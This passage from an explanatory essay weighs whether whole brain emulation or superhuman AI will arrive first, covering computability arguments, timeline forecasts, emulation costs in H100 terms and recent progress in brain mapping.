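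Even with these limits, the results show that ordinary digital computers can do a great deal of expert work, including on new problems, without copying anyone's brain. Any task a program can do is computable, so no emulation is needed to show that human-level performance on those tasks is computable. This holds even if, as a follower of Penrose might object, the models learned from billions of pages written by people whose insight was not computable.

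AI systems provide much less evidence than an emulation would about whether the brain's own activity is computable, since they reach their answers in other ways. Showing that an AI system has the full range of human abilities would also take a very long series of tests, because each ability has to be demonstrated separately and nobody has a complete list of them. A mathematician, for example, can sense that a student is lost, decide that a problem is worth ten years of work, and take up the cello at 50. A faithful emulation of her would have all her abilities, including ones that nobody thought to test, because it would work as her brain did.

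### Whether emulation or AI comes first

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, human emulation will almost certainly arrive after AI systems that match or exceed people. Its author expects such systems within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. The experts' earliest dates for human emulation are in the mid-2040s, and most of those are for running a brain for a few seconds.

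Superhuman AI could speed up the development of brain emulation, but it would still take about six months if nearly everything went right the first time, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown in a dish take 1 to 3 months to mature, so finding the rules by which they change would take 3 to 12 months. Checking the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, as would scanning a human brain.

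The same assessment estimates that one emulation would occupy the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor used for AI, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It would run at most about five times faster than a brain. At that speed, the equivalent of one hour of human thinking would cost $4,000 to $16,000, far more than hiring the original mathematician. The author expects purpose-built AI to be cheaper still. These figures are rough, and the author worked them out with extensive help from an AI model.

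The assessment's claim that the two sets of forecasts have "essentially no overlap" is too strong. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Schons has suggested that the first human emulation might, optimistically, arrive by the late 2040s, but added that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 memory survey gave human emulation an even chance only by 2125. Forecasts for AI have also been getting earlier, and prediction markets now put it in the 2030s. Emulation would probably come first only if work on it went unusually well and AI stalled.

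Faster progress in brain mapping could narrow the gap. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that correcting the tracing alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole map could take about five years and cost $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron a distinctive colour, and better tracing software. The 2026 assessment's author accepts that much larger budgets might shorten the schedule for human brains too, but doubts that anyone will spend that much before AI arrives.

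Others hope that an emulation could leave out most of the brain's chemistry. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a debate about a plan to upload people, includes an argument for this based on reaction times. People can respond to events within a fraction of a second, so each neuron involved must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse little farther than across a synapse, so slower processes inside the cell can't take part in the response. A scan might then need to record little beyond the synapses and the proteins in the membranes, although labelling those proteins would be the main obstacle.

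This is a good argument about quick responses, but it doesn't cover learning. Synapses change over minutes, hours and days, which gives the slower chemistry plenty of time to act.

A long international halt to AI development could also allow emulation to arrive before AI, if it didn't stop brain research as well. Without such a halt, progress towards emulation might help AI arrive first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers the possibility that a group will discover the brain's most powerful algorithms before anyone completes an emulation. That group could build an AI system from the algorithms alone, whereas an emulation would also need the memories and habits of a particular person.

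If superhuman AI comes before brain emulation, it will already have shown that machines can outperform people. An emulation would then matter mainly as evidence about the brain, since it could still show whether a person's own way of thinking is computable.
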